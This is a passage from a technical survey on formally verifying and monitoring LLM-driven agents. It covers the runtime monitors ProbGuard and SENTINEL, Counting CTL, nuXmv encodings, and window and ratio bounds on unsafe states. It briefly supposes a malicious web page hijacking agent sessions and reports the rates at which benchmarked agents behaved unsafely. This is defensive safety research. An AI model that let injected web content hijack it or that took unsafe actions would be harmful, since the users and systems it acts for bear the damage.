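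More data doesn't help if the states leave out something important. Wang and colleagues note that their error bounds don't cover abstractions in which the future depends on more than the current state. Suppose a malicious web page hijacks one session in ten, and the agent then makes an unsafe call in each of that session's ten rounds, while the other sessions stay safe. If the states don't record the hijacking, the estimated chain has a 10% chance of an unsafe call in every round. The chain gives the correct average of one unsafe call per session, but it underestimates the chance of a session with no unsafe calls (35% instead of 90%) and makes long runs of unsafe calls seem almost impossible.

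The opposite can also happen. If we merge s0 and s3 in the random version of the four-state agent and estimate the chain from a long recording, the long-run frequency of unsafe states is still correct (1/21). But the chain also gives a 1/11 chance of another unsafe call two steps after the last one, which is impossible for the real agent. So an estimated chain may be good enough to bound the average but useless for a gap or window bound.

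ProbGuard reduced unsafe behaviour when used as a monitor. Without it, the household agent, which used GPT-4o-mini, behaved unsafely in 40.63% of cases and completed 59.38% of tasks. With a threshold of 0.9, stopping the agent reduced the unsafe share to 2.60% but also reduced task completion to 10.42%. Warning the agent instead resulted in unsafe behaviour in 14.07% of cases and completion of 47.74% of tasks.

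The driving tests used software that contains no language model. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms and gave up to 15.84 seconds' warning of a violation, though only 0.01 seconds in one scenario. A threshold of 0.7 gave the longest warning, 38.66 seconds, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. These results show that a rough model can be useful for warnings, but they don't establish a bound on the agent's behaviour.

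### Checking a tree of sampled runs

*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests simulated household robots controlled by language models against safety rules written in temporal logic, without estimating probabilities. Some rules forbid a state outright or under a condition, such as "when the oven is on, there must be no paper next to it". Others concern order, such as "if the stove is on, it must eventually be turned off". The paper leaves out rules with deadlines because current household simulators don't keep time accurately enough.

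SENTINEL tests whether the language model can translate the rules into LTL, whether its high-level plan obeys them, and whether its detailed actions do. For the third test, the robot attempts each task five times. SENTINEL merges the attempts into a tree, in which attempts that begin the same way share a branch, and checks CTL versions of the rules on it. For rules that must hold on all runs, the main benefit of the tree is speed. Checking 100 attempts took 0.82 seconds with the tree and 18 seconds when SENTINEL checked each attempt separately.

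The tree under-approximates the agent, so it can miss violations. If 10% of attempts violate a rule, a sample of five attempts will contain no violation 59% of the time. Zhan and colleagues state that their method detects violations but gives no formal guarantee. They consider a full model impractical because realistic environments have too many states and no manageable probability model exists for a language model's outputs. These outputs also change with the prompt, sampling settings and model version, so a chain estimated before an update may not describe the agent afterwards.

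The detected violations are still informative. With GPT-5.5 in control, 67.3% of attempts were safe, and 51.7% were both safe and successful. When a language model replaced the logic checker as judge, it failed to correctly identify the violation in nearly 83% of the unsafe attempts.

### Building an agent to fit a formula

If the environment is already a Markov decision process, an algorithm can look from the start for a controller that satisfies a formula. In *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025), the user supplies the PCTL formula and the algorithm constructs a policy that meets it.

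The simplest such formulas are lists of requirements of the form "avoid state a forever with probability at least p". An algorithm can find a suitable policy for these in polynomial time. Ohlmann and colleagues extend this to a fragment of PCTL called Continuing PCTL, in which one probability requirement can contain another. For example, a formula can require the agent to stay safe with probability at least 0.99, either forever or until it hands over to a supervisor in a state from which the chance of staying safe forever is at least 0.999. Their algorithm computes lower bounds on these probabilities and improves them step by step. It finds a policy whenever some policy exceeds every required probability by a small margin.

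Synthesis quickly becomes intractable for richer formulas. If a policy may use the whole history and choose at random, nobody knows whether an algorithm can solve the synthesis problem for PCTL in general. Ohlmann and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can solve it for an extension of PCTL with operators such as "within n steps".

### Which systems bound a frequency

None of these three approaches limits how often unsafe states occur. SENTINEL uses "never" rules and ordering rules. ProbGuard checks "never" rules and, for traffic laws, deadlines such as stopping within 100 time steps of a yellow light. Continuing PCTL bounds the probability of entering an unsafe state at all, so it gives the same result for an agent that is certain to enter one once and an agent that enters one in every round.

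This is partly a matter of choice, because plain LTL and CTL can express some of the bounds. Gap 3 is AG(u → AX(¬u ∧ AX ¬u)), which means that after every unsafe state, the next two states are safe on all runs. In ProbGuard's stove rule, the number is in the label. The model marks a state once the agent has been away for ten minutes, and the formula only requires that this mark never appears. A finite automaton of the kind Agentproof uses can also count up to a fixed limit, but it can't express a ratio bound in general, because that requires a running balance with no upper limit.

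The review compares seven verification and enforcement systems on the order of actions, memory and personal data, tool safety, credentials, multiple agents and adversarial attacks, but not on how often agents enter unsafe states. Of its 38 studies, 13 use temporal logic and only one, ProbGuard, uses a probabilistic model. The review rates the certainty of nine main claims on GRADE, a scale from medicine, and puts seven in the lowest category and none in the highest. The LTL checks it covers handle plans of only 5 to 30 actions.

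### Translating rules from plain language

People usually state safety rules in plain language, so someone has to translate them into formulas. The review calls this step the bottleneck, because checking the wrong formula gives false assurance, however good the checker is. Its main evidence is that language models translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of descriptions correctly into PDDL, a language for planning problems.

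The review takes these figures from a survey of planning research, which cites *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). That benchmark has 145,918 descriptions, each paired with a PDDL file, from three toy domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. A translation counts as correct if it represents the same planning problem as the reference file. The low end of the range, 24.8%, is GPT-4o's score without any special training, and the high end, 34.2%, is Gemma 2 27B's score after training on the task.

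The figures are also weak evidence about safety rules, because each description covers only a starting situation and a goal, and the models received the rules of the domain ready-made. Many of the models' errors came from adding type declarations that the domain didn't use. Still, the benchmark shows that a superficial check can mislead. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% were readable and 94.4% described a solvable problem, but most described the wrong problem. The review rates the certainty of this evidence as very low.

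Tests with LTL are more relevant, but their results vary widely. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o was correct 14.7% of the time even with five worked examples, mainly because it used names for the basic facts that didn't match the ones provided, or invented new ones. For an earlier tool, NL2Spec, the review reports accuracy from 44.4% to 86.11%, depending on how the user helps resolve ambiguities. Newer models did better in SENTINEL, where the prompt lists the permitted names.

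| Test | Target | Translator | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | PDDL | GPT-4o | 24.8% |
| Zuo and colleagues | PDDL | Gemma 2 27B, trained on the task | 34.2% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | LTL | GPT-4o with five examples | 14.7% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | LTL | the paper's own system | 27.8% |
| Zhan and colleagues | LTL | GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Zhan and colleagues | LTL | Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% |
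| Zhan and colleagues | LTL | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5% |

The type of rule affects translation accuracy as much as the choice of model does. In SENTINEL, GPT-5 correctly translated 99.3% of ordering rules but only 36.7% of rules that forbid a state, and models had the most trouble with conditional prohibitions. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports near-perfect results on most of its benchmark, but models repeatedly mistranslated a few requirements. Requirements with a clear trigger, response and time span were the easiest, even when they looked complicated. "Unsafe states must be rare" has none of these, and SENTINEL includes no rules like it, so SENTINEL's scores don't measure how well models would translate a frequency bound.

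### Testing the formula

A few quick tests can catch common mistakes in a formula, whoever writes it. The first is for *vacuous truth*. The gap formula AG(u → AX(¬u ∧ AX ¬u)) holds in any model without reachable unsafe states, because its condition never applies. This can happen by accident, for example if the model uses the label "unsafe" and the formula uses "u". We can detect this by checking EF u, which fails if no reachable state is labeled "u". More generally, we can replace part of a formula with "false" and run the check again. If AG(u → false) also holds, the requirement after the arrow made no difference to the result.

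Fairness conditions can also make a formula vacuously true. If the check covers only runs that visit a certain state infinitely often, and no run does, then every "on all runs" formula is true. A separate check should confirm that at least one fair run exists.

The next test uses short runs with known answers. For gap 3, a run that is unsafe only at positions 1 and 3 must fail, and a run that is unsafe only at positions 1 and 4 must pass. Each run becomes a small model with a single path, which ends in a safe state that repeats forever.

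| Formula | Unsafe at 1 and 3 (must fail) | Unsafe at 1 and 4 (must pass) |
|---|---|---|
| AG(u → AX ¬u) | passes: too weak | passes |
| AG(u → AX(¬u ∧ AX ¬u)) | fails | passes |
| AG(u → AX(¬u ∧ AX(¬u ∧ AX ¬u))) | fails | fails: too strict |

A formula is too weak if it accepts the bad run and too strict if it rejects the good one. Recorded incidents also make good test runs if someone has checked their labels.

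Testing a formula on single runs can't reveal a wrong path quantifier, because A and E mean the same thing when there is only one path. The formula AG(u → EX(¬u ∧ EX ¬u)) gives the right answer on both runs in the table, but it only requires that two safe steps are possible after an unsafe state. Catching this error requires a branching model in which an unsafe state can lead either to a long safe stretch or directly to another unsafe state. The formula with E holds in that model, although the correct formula does not. The four-state agent also works as a test if we add a transition from s2 to s0, which lets the agent skip the review. A correct formula for gap 3 no longer holds after this change.

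If two people or two language models translate the same rule independently, a program can compare the results. Zhan and colleagues do this to grade translations against a reference. They convert both LTL formulas and their negations into automata and search for a run that satisfies one formula but not the other. If such a run exists, whoever wrote the rule can decide whether it is acceptable without reading either formula.

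## Checking totals, gaps and windows

The CTL formula for gap 3 has two nested AX operators, one for each step that must be safe after an unsafe state. A gap of 1,000 would need 999. In Counting CTL (CCTL), Laroussinie and colleagues replace the nesting with a numerical constraint on "until" that limits how many states of each kind the run has passed through. These constraints can express count, gap and window bounds, but ratio bounds also need subtraction.

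### How to read a counting constraint

The basic formula is E φ U_[C] ψ. It holds at a state if some run from there reaches a state that satisfies ψ, all the states before it satisfy φ, and those earlier states together meet the constraint C. With A in place of E, every run must do this.

A constraint compares a sum of counts with a fixed number, as in #u ≤ 3 or 5·#severe + #minor ≥ 21. Here #f is the number of earlier states that satisfy f, and f may be any formula. For example, #(EX u) counts the earlier states from which the agent can reach an unsafe state in one step. The symbol ⊥ is true in no state and ⊤ is true in every state, so #⊤ counts all earlier states.

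The formula EF_[C] ψ is short for E ⊤ U_[C] ψ, and AG_[C] ψ is short for ¬EF_[C] ¬ψ. The second formula means that ψ holds at every state the agent can reach by a path that meets C.

The constraint counts only states before the current one. EF_[#u = 0] u therefore holds at s0 in the four-state agent, because the agent can reach s2 without passing through an unsafe state first. If the count included s2, the formula could never hold. With this convention, the ordinary operators are special cases. EX ψ is the same as EF_[#⊤ = 1] ψ, and E φ U ψ is the same as EF_[#¬φ = 0] ψ.

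### The three bounds as formulas

| Bound | Formula |
|---|---|
| At most k unsafe states in total | AG_[#u ≥ k+1] ⊥ |
| At least d steps from one unsafe state to the next (d ≥ 2) | AG(u → AX ¬EF_[#⊤ ≤ d−2] u) |
| At most k unsafe states in any n | AG ¬EF_[#⊤ = n ∧ #u ≥ k+1] ⊤ |

The count formula requires ⊥ after any prefix with k+1 unsafe states. Nothing satisfies ⊥, so no such prefix may exist. For k = 2, the four-state agent violates the formula with the prefix s0 s2 s3 s0 s2 s3 s0 s2. The violation shows up one state later, at s3, because the constraint doesn't cover the current state. This delay never causes a missed violation, since every state has a successor.

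In the gap formula, AX moves one step past the unsafe state, and the rest forbids another unsafe state within the next d−2 steps. Without AX, the check would start at the unsafe state itself and fail immediately. For d = 3, the formula covers the first and second states after s2, which are s3 and s0. Both are safe, so the bound holds. For d = 4, it also covers the third state, which can be s2 again, so the bound fails.

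In the window formula, AG means that a window can start at any reachable state. The constraint checks for a stretch of exactly n states with more than k unsafe ones. With k = 1, the four-state agent passes for n = 3 but fails for n = 4, because the stretch s2 s3 s0 s2 contains the unsafe state s2 twice.

The left side of "until" can restart a count. The formula AG ¬E ¬review U_[#u ≥ 2] ⊤ forbids two unsafe states without a review between them, and the four-state agent satisfies it. The constraint #u ≥ 2 ∧ #review = 0 would have the same effect, but it uses "and", which can increase the computation needed for checking.

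### Shorter formulas with no new power

Without subtraction, CCTL can't express anything that CTL can't. Laroussinie and colleagues prove this with a translation that lowers the constants in a constraint as the run uses them up. To translate EF_[#u ≥ 3] ⊤:

1. Wait for the next unsafe state.
2. Take one step past it and continue with the constraint #u ≥ 2.
3. Repeat until the constraint is #u ≥ 0, which is always true.

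After simplification, "at most two unsafe states" becomes ¬EF(u ∧ EX EF(u ∧ EX EF u)).

The formula for a window has two constants, the number of states left in the window and the number of unsafe states still needed to exceed the limit. Every state lowers the first by one, and an unsafe state also lowers the second by one. For "at most 5 in any 100", there are at most 101 × 7 = 707 combinations of the two, and each becomes one subformula. A checker that stores each subformula once can handle this. Written out in full, the formula would repeat its innermost parts more than a billion times.

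In general, the CTL translation of a formula of length L can have about 2^(L²) distinct subformulas. Some growth is unavoidable, for two reasons. First, constants are written in binary, so EF_[#tick < n] A contains a number with about log n digits, but every equivalent CTL formula nests at least n temporal operators. Second, constraints can use "and", which causes growth even when the only constant is 1. For example, the CCTL formula EF_[#private ≥ 1 ∧ #untrusted ≥ 1 ∧ #send ≥ 1] ⊤ checks whether an agent can read private data, open an untrusted page and send a message outside in the same run, in any order. An equivalent CTL formula must account for the possible orders, so its length grows exponentially with the number of labels.

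### Single constraints are cheap

Checking remains P-complete, as for CTL, if each constraint is a single sum whose coefficients are all 1. The labelling algorithm still works, but it must now find paths with the right count. For "at most", it computes the smallest count on any path between each pair of states, using a standard shortest-path algorithm. For "at least", it looks for large counts, which can grow without limit if a path can repeat a loop that contains a counted state.

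The checker handles exact counts by halving them. Two states are linked by a path with a count of 1,000,000 if some state between them has a count of 500,000 on each side. The checker first finds all pairs linked by a count of one, then combines them into larger counts. A count of a million takes about 20 rounds, so the checker doesn't need a million copies of the graph. Formulas that begin with A need an extra construction, which turns them into an ordinary CTL question about a somewhat larger graph.

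The cycle test for FG ¬u gives an even simpler way to check a plain count bound. If the test finds an unsafe state on a cycle, the bound fails for every k. Otherwise, merging each strongly connected component into a single node leaves a graph without cycles. One pass over this graph finds the largest number of unsafe states on any path, which is the smallest k for which the bound holds.

### Why combined constraints are harder

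Model checking becomes Δ₂ᵖ-complete (polynomial time with an NP oracle) once constraints may contain "and", "or" and "not", or coefficients greater than 1.

The upper bound relies on a compact certificate. A path that meets the constraint may have to be exponentially long, because the constants are in binary, so the certificate can't list its states. It lists how often the path uses each transition instead. Here is one for a path of the four-state agent that starts and ends at s0:

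| Transition | Times used |
|---|---|
| s0 to s2 | 300,000 |
| s2 to s3 | 300,000 |
| s3 to s0 | 300,000 |
| s0 to s1 | 200,000 |
| s1 to s0 | 200,000 |

Two tests show whether such numbers describe a real path. The transitions used must form a connected graph, since otherwise the numbers could describe two separate loops. The path must also enter each state as often as it leaves it, except that if the first and last states differ, it leaves the first one extra time and enters the last one extra time. This is Euler's condition for a walk that uses every edge of a graph exactly once. The table passes both tests. Its numbers add up to #⊤ = 1,300,000, and those for transitions leaving s2 add up to #u = 300,000, so five numbers replace a list of 1.3 million states.

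An EG formula requires an infinite path, along which the constraint can switch between true and false. But counts never fall, so each comparison changes its truth value at most twice. Laroussinie and colleagues therefore split the path into a few parts in which every comparison keeps its value, and use one certificate per part. The checker queries the oracle about each subformula, from smallest to largest, which puts the whole problem in Δ₂ᵖ.

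The hardness proof encodes truth assignments as paths. For each variable x, the path must pass through one of two states, one for "x is true" and one for "x is false". The comparison #x = 1 tests which of the two it passed through, so a constraint can encode any propositional formula. Deciding whether some path satisfies the constraint then amounts to solving the satisfiability problem for propositional logic, which is NP-complete.

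To raise the lower bound from NP to Δ₂ᵖ, the proof uses a series of puzzles, each of which may depend on whether earlier ones had a solution. A path can show that a puzzle has a solution by including it, but no single path can show that there is none, so a nested formula checks that case. All the constants in this proof are small, so keeping n and k small doesn't remove the difficulty in general.

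Large coefficients can also make checking hard when the total must be exact. Suppose a path can visit or skip each of several states, each with its own weight. Checking whether some path has a total weight of exactly c then means solving subset-sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the weights add up to c. Small coefficients don't cause this difficulty, because 3·#u can be written as #u + #u + #u. An upper limit on a weighted total, such as 5·#severe + #minor ≤ 20, is easy to check even with large weights, because the checker only has to find the heaviest path.

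### Windows are easier than their fragment

The window formula contains an "and", so it belongs to the Δ₂ᵖ-complete fragment, but window bounds are easy to check. For each state, we can compute the largest number of unsafe states in any stretch of n states that starts there. For n = 1, this is 1 if the state is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. For larger n, we take the largest value among the state's successors for stretches of n − 1 states, and add 1 if the state itself is unsafe.

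| Stretch starts at | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| s2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| s3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The largest entry in each column is the tightest k for that window length. It is 1 for n = 3 and 2 for n = 4, which matches the earlier verdicts. Computing each column takes one pass over the transitions, so a window of 100 on a graph with two million transitions takes about 200 million simple steps. For very large n, a version of the halving method runs in polynomial time even when n is written in binary.

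The Δ₂ᵖ result is therefore a reason for caution with formulas that combine many labels or require exact weighted totals, but not a reason to avoid window bounds.

### Counts that carry over

In CCTL, each nested path quantifier starts counting again from zero. The formula AG EF_[#u ≤ 1] plan requires that from every reachable state the agent can return to planning with at most one unsafe state on the way. Unsafe states from earlier in the run aren't counted. The four-state agent satisfies the formula. From s2 it passes through s2 and s3 before it reaches s0, and only s2 is unsafe.

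This restart reduces the computation needed for checking. Whether a formula holds depends only on the current state, so the checker can label each state once and reuse the label. If counts carried over, the same formula could hold on the first visit to a state and fail on the tenth.

Sometimes the designer wants a running total, and Laroussinie and colleagues offer two ways to write one. In the first, the formula z[u].φ sets a variable z to zero and counts unsafe states from then on, and φ can refer to z at any depth. For example, z[u].AG EF(plan ∧ z ≤ 1) requires that the agent can always return to planning with at most one unsafe state *since the start*. The four-state agent violates this formula because after two unsafe calls the total can never return to one. In the second, all counts carry over automatically, and an operator N ("from now on") resets them.

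Both versions are still only as expressive as CTL, but model checking becomes PSPACE-complete. The hardness proof uses quantified Boolean formulas, in which "there is a value" and "for every value" alternate. The run determines the values of the variables, nested EF and AF operators reproduce the alternation, and one counter per clause records whether the choices so far have satisfied that clause. These counters must keep their values each time the quantifier changes, which is impossible if counting restarts. Polynomial memory is enough because the checker can stop each counter just above the largest constant in the formula.

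| What the constraints allow | Model checking | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| One sum, all coefficients 1 | P-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| "And", "or", "not", or larger coefficients | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Named or accumulating counts, without subtraction | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

Satisfiability is one exponential harder than for CTL because the translation into CTL can itself make the formula exponentially longer.

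### Adding a counter to the model

Common model checkers don't accept CCTL formulas, but we can add a counter to the model instead. For a total limit of k, the counter needs the values 0 to k+1, where k+1 means the limit has been exceeded. A model with |Q| states then grows to at most |Q|(k+2) states, which is 20 for the four-state agent with k = 3.

The following model is for nuXmv, a checker from the Italian research institute FBK. The *nuXmv 2.0.0 User Manual* (Bozzano, Cavada and colleagues, 2019) describes its language. VAR declares variables, DEFINE names an expression, and ASSIGN gives initial and next values. When a variable is assigned a set in braces, it can take any value in that set.

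```
MODULE main
VAR
  state : {s0, s1, s2, s3};
  c : 0..4;
DEFINE
  u := (state = s2);
ASSIGN
  init(state) := s0;
  next(state) := case
    state = s0 : {s1, s2};
    state = s2 : s3;
    TRUE : s0;
  esac;
  init(c) := 0;
  next(c) := case
    u & c < 4 : c + 1;
    TRUE : c;
  esac;

INVARSPEC c <= 3;
CTLSPEC AG (u -> ABG 1..2 !u);
```

Like a CCTL constraint, c counts the unsafe states strictly before the current one. INVARSPEC requires its condition to hold in every reachable state. The condition fails here, and the shortest counterexample has 12 states, with the fourth unsafe call in the eleventh.

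The last line expresses the gap of 3 without a counter. `ABG 1..2` means "on all runs, at each of the next two steps". The line holds for this agent but fails if 2 is changed to 3. nuXmv can also compute the gap. `COMPUTE MIN [u, EX u]` gives the shortest distance from an unsafe state to a state with an unsafe successor. That distance is 2 here, and the step to the unsafe successor brings the gap to 3. The more obvious `MIN [u, u]` returns 0 because the starting state already satisfies the target.

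The manual warns that COMPUTE can give wrong results if some state has no successor. The command check_fsm detects such states. The manual also warns that INVARSPEC ignores fairness conditions, so a bound that should apply only to fair runs needs CTLSPEC AG.

For a window, the obvious method is a shift register, which remembers whether each of the last n−1 states was unsafe. These lines, added to the model, check "at most 1 in any 4":

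```
VAR
  b1 : boolean;
  b2 : boolean;
  b3 : boolean;
ASSIGN
  init(b1) := FALSE;  next(b1) := u;
  init(b2) := FALSE;  next(b2) := b1;
  init(b3) := FALSE;  next(b3) := b2;

INVARSPEC count(u, b1, b2, b3) <= 1;
```

The check fails on s0 s2 s3 s0 s2. Without b3, the same lines check "at most 1 in any 3", which holds.

A shift register can have up to 2^(n−1) different contents, which is far too many for a long window, but many of them are equivalent. With k = 1, for example, only the time since the last unsafe state matters. The smallest deterministic automaton for "at most k in any n" has as many states as there are ways to choose k positions out of n, plus one for "violated".

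We can save much more memory by letting the model guess where a bad window starts. Two counters are enough, one for the length of the window so far and one for its unsafe states:

```
VAR
  t : 0..4;
  w : 0..2;
ASSIGN
  init(t) := 0;
  next(t) := case
    t = 0 : {0, 1};
    t < 4 : t + 1;
    TRUE : t;
  esac;
  init(w) := 0;
  next(w) := case
    next(t) = 0 | t = 4 | !u | w = 2 : w;
    TRUE : w + 1;
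  esac;

INVARSPEC w <= 1;
```

As long as t is 0, the window may start at any step. INVARSPEC covers every possible start, so it finds a bad window if one exists.

| Memory values | 1 in any 4 | 1 in any 20 | 5 in any 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift register | 8 | 524,288 | about 6 × 10^29 |
| Smallest deterministic automaton | 4 | 20 | about 75 million |
| Guessed start, at most | 15 | 63 | 707 |

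Counters have limits too. Laroussinie and colleagues point out that they require changes to the model and are awkward when the thing to count is itself a temporal formula, such as #(EX u). A label in the model can't refer directly to the result of a CTL check, so the modeller must first find the states that satisfy EX u and label them.

According to FBK's *nuXmv Download*, nuXmv is only for non-commercial or academic use. Companies can use NuSMV, the open-source checker from which nuXmv inherits the features used here. NuSMV's developers released *Version 2.7.1* in September 2025.

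### Weakly hard deadlines

Real-time engineering has used window bounds for decades. A hard real-time system must meet every deadline, but Bernat, Burns and Llamosí (2001), in *Weakly-Hard Real-Time Systems*, defined systems that can tolerate a specified number of misses within a window. They also worked out when one such constraint implies another.

A long-run percentage would not be enough for such systems. Gujarati (2019) gives the example of a controller that runs every 10 milliseconds to balance an upside-down pendulum. In the long run, the pendulum remains stable if at least 76.51% of the controller's iterations succeed. But this figure doesn't show whether the pendulum would remain stable during a burst of failures. A window bound rules out bursts such as 50 failed iterations at the start, which would leave the controller without feedback for half a second.

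*WeaklyHard.jl* (Vreman, Pates and Maggio, 2022) describes a tool that handles four types of constraint. If we treat a missed deadline as an unsafe state, three of them translate directly into CCTL.

| Constraint | In terms of unsafe states | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| AnyMiss(x, n) | at most x unsafe in any n | the window formula with k = x |
| AnyHit(x, n) | at least x safe in any n | the window formula with k = n − x |
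| RowMiss(x) | at most x unsafe in a row | AG ¬E u U_[#u ≥ x+1] ⊤ |
| RowHit(x, n) | at least x safe in a row in any n | depends on order, so an automaton is easier |

WeaklyHard.jl builds a minimal automaton for one constraint or a set of them, which we can then run in step with a model of the agent. In its documentation, the automaton for "at least one hit in any three" has three states. Adding "at least two hits in a row in any six" raises this to seven, while a shift register for six jobs would have 32 possible contents. The tool also removes redundant constraints. For example, it reduces "no two misses in a row", "at most 3 misses in any 5" and "at most 1 miss in any 7" to the last, which implies the other two.

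Weakly hard constraints count *jobs*, the successive runs of a task. For an agent that calls tools, the closest equivalent of a job is a tool call. If the label "call" marks s1 and s2, replacing #⊤ = n with #call = n in the window formula gives "at most k unsafe calls in any n calls". Counting calls instead of states can change the verdict. The four-state agent has at most one unsafe state in any three states, but it can make three unsafe calls in a row, with a review and a planning step after each, so it violates even "at most 2 unsafe calls in any 3 calls".

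The notation also causes mistakes. Engineers often write such a constraint as a pair (m, k), where k is the length of the window, but m can stand for hits or misses. *REPOSE* (2026), which lets some tasks miss a bounded number of deadlines for security, describes the pair in one place as at least m deadlines met and in another as at most m missed. With (1, 10), the first reading allows nine misses in ten and the second allows one.

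The numbers in a window bound have to come from what the system can withstand. *Global Scheduling of Weakly-Hard Real-Time Tasks using Job-Level Priority Classes* describes the control algorithms on the CALLISTO rocket's computers, which lose negligible performance when they occasionally miss a deadline. *SAW* (2020) presents a tool that takes a model of the physical system and a limit on deadline misses, then tries to prove that the system stays safe forever if deadline misses stay within that limit.

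## Checking the share of unsafe states at every point of a run

We check a window bound by comparing two counts with two fixed numbers. The number of unsafe states that a prefix-ratio bound allows grows with the length of the run, so to check this bound we have to compare one count with another. This requires a *diagonal* constraint, which is one that contains a subtraction.

### From a ratio to a balance

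Suppose the bound p is a fraction a/b of whole numbers, #u counts the unsafe states so far, and #⊤ counts all states so far. The share of unsafe states is at most p exactly when b·#u − a·#⊤ is at most zero. We can track this difference starting from zero, adding b − a for each unsafe state and subtracting a for every other state. The run breaks the bound when the difference exceeds zero.

In CCTL with subtraction, the bound is AG_[b·#u − a·#⊤ ≥ 1] ⊥. As in the formula for a count bound, no prefix may meet the constraint. Such constraints can also express possibility. In an example by Laroussinie and colleagues, EF_[100·#error − #⊤ < 0] P means that some run reaches P with errors in fewer than 1% of the states before it.

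The table follows the balance on the four-state agent's worst run, which repeats s0 s2 s3.

| p | Unsafe / other | s0 | s2 | s3 | s0 | s2 | s3 | s0 | s2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | +1 / −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 |
| 2/5 | +3 / −2 | −2 | 1 | −1 | −3 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −1 |
| 1/3 | +2 / −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 1/20 | +19 / −1 | −1 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 35 | 34 | 33 | 52 |

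For p = 2/5, the run breaks the bound only on the prefix s0 s2. For p = 1/3, it breaks the bound by the same amount at every unsafe call. For p = 1/20, the balance rises by 17 with each pass through the loop.

### Why CTL can't express the bound

Laroussinie and colleagues prove that no CTL formula is equivalent to a bound of this kind. For every CTL formula, there is a finite automaton that accepts the trees in which the formula holds. From it we can build a second finite automaton that accepts exactly the prefixes that occur in these trees. If a CTL formula expressed the ratio bound, the second automaton would accept exactly the prefixes on which the balance never exceeds zero.

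No finite automaton can check that the share of unsafe states stays at or below a bound p at every point of a run. Take p = 1/2, so that after j safe states a run may continue with up to j unsafe ones. An automaton with ten locations must reach the same location after two different numbers of safe states, for example three and eight. From then on it treats the two prefixes alike, so it can't enforce the bound, which allows eight unsafe states in a row after eight safe ones but not after three. LTL and CTL* formulas also correspond to finite automata, so they can't express the bound either.

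### Finding the heaviest path

Checking the bound on a given model is nevertheless easy. We give each state its weight, b − a or −a, and look for a path from the start whose total weight is positive:

1. For each state, store the largest balance found so far on a path that ends there. At first only s0 has a value, which is its own weight.
2. Go through all the transitions. For a transition from s to t, add the weight of t to the value stored at s. If the result is larger than the value stored at t, replace that value.
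3. Repeat step 2 until a round changes nothing, or until there have been as many rounds as there are states. If a value still rises in this last round, the agent can reach a cycle with positive weight.

If there is a positive cycle, the bound fails, because repeating the cycle enough times raises any balance above zero. If there is no positive cycle, cutting the cycles out of a path never lowers its weight, so each state has a heaviest path that visits no state twice, and the stored values are exact. The bound then holds if no stored value exceeds zero.

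| p | s0 | s1 | s2 | s3 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 | holds |
| 2/5 | −2 | −4 | 1 | −1 | fails on s0 s2 |
| 1/20 | rises | rises | rises | rises | fails, positive cycle s0 s2 s3 |

This is the Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths, with the signs reversed. In the worst case, its running time grows with the number of states times the number of transitions. A million states and two million transitions would take two trillion steps, but the algorithm often stops after far fewer rounds. Writing a and b in binary doesn't increase the number of steps, because the algorithm only adds and compares numbers.

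A counterexample can have many more steps than the computation that finds it. Suppose p is 0.333333 and the four-state agent must first pass through 100 safe states. The loop s0 s2 s3 has a weight of 1, while the balance after the safe states is about −33 million. The algorithm soon finds the positive cycle and reports that the bound fails, but the agent needs about 33 million passes through the loop to exceed the bound. If the agent will only run for 10,000 steps, this violation doesn't matter. We can instead compute the heaviest path of each length up to 10,000, in the same way as for a window.

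The computation by length also lets a designer ignore the first few positions. With p = 2/5, the four-state agent satisfies the bound from the third position onwards.

Some specifications concern only the share at the end of a run of known length. *A Linear Temporal Logic of Frequencies on Series of Events* (2026) presents a logic for this case. In its example, half of four coin tosses must be tails. A run that starts with two tails can still satisfy this, but one that starts with three cannot. A prefix-ratio bound of 1/2 would fail both runs at the first toss, when the share of tails is 1.

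### Counting from every state

The formula for a window begins with AG so that a window can start anywhere, but the formula for a ratio should not. In CCTL, the count restarts at every state that AG covers, including the unsafe ones. With AG, the ratio formula would be AG ¬EF_[b·#u − a·#⊤ ≥ 1] ⊤. At s2, the stretch that consists of s2 alone has an unsafe share of 100%, so this formula fails for every p below 1. For any such p, it is equivalent to AG ¬u on every model.

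A similar formula can be correct in other logics. *Temporal specifications with accumulative values* (Boker, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) extends CTL with averages that are always taken from the beginning of the computation. If a variable *safe* is 1 on safe states and 0 on unsafe ones, AG(Avg(safe) ≥ 1/2) expresses the prefix-ratio bound for p = 1/2. Model checking is decidable if the formulas use only EX, EF, AX and AG.

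A CCTL specification that has to cover stretches starting anywhere in a run needs some slack, c. The bound "at most pn + c unsafe states in any stretch of n states" allows a balance of up to bc. When bc is a whole number, the formula is AG ¬EF_[b·#u − a·#⊤ ≥ bc+1] ⊤.

For p = 1/3, an unsafe state adds 2 to the balance and any other state subtracts 1. The highest balance on any stretch of a run of the four-state agent is 2, reached on s2 alone and on s2 s3 s0 s2. Dividing by b = 3 gives the earlier slack of 2/3. Since the balance never reaches 3, AG ¬EF_[3·#u − #⊤ ≥ 3] ⊤ holds.

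To find the smallest sufficient slack for any model, we run the heaviest-path algorithm, but start every reachable state with its own weight as its value. We then divide the largest final value by b to get the slack. If the algorithm finds a positive cycle, no slack is enough. Whether such a cycle exists depends only on the long-run frequencies of the cycles.

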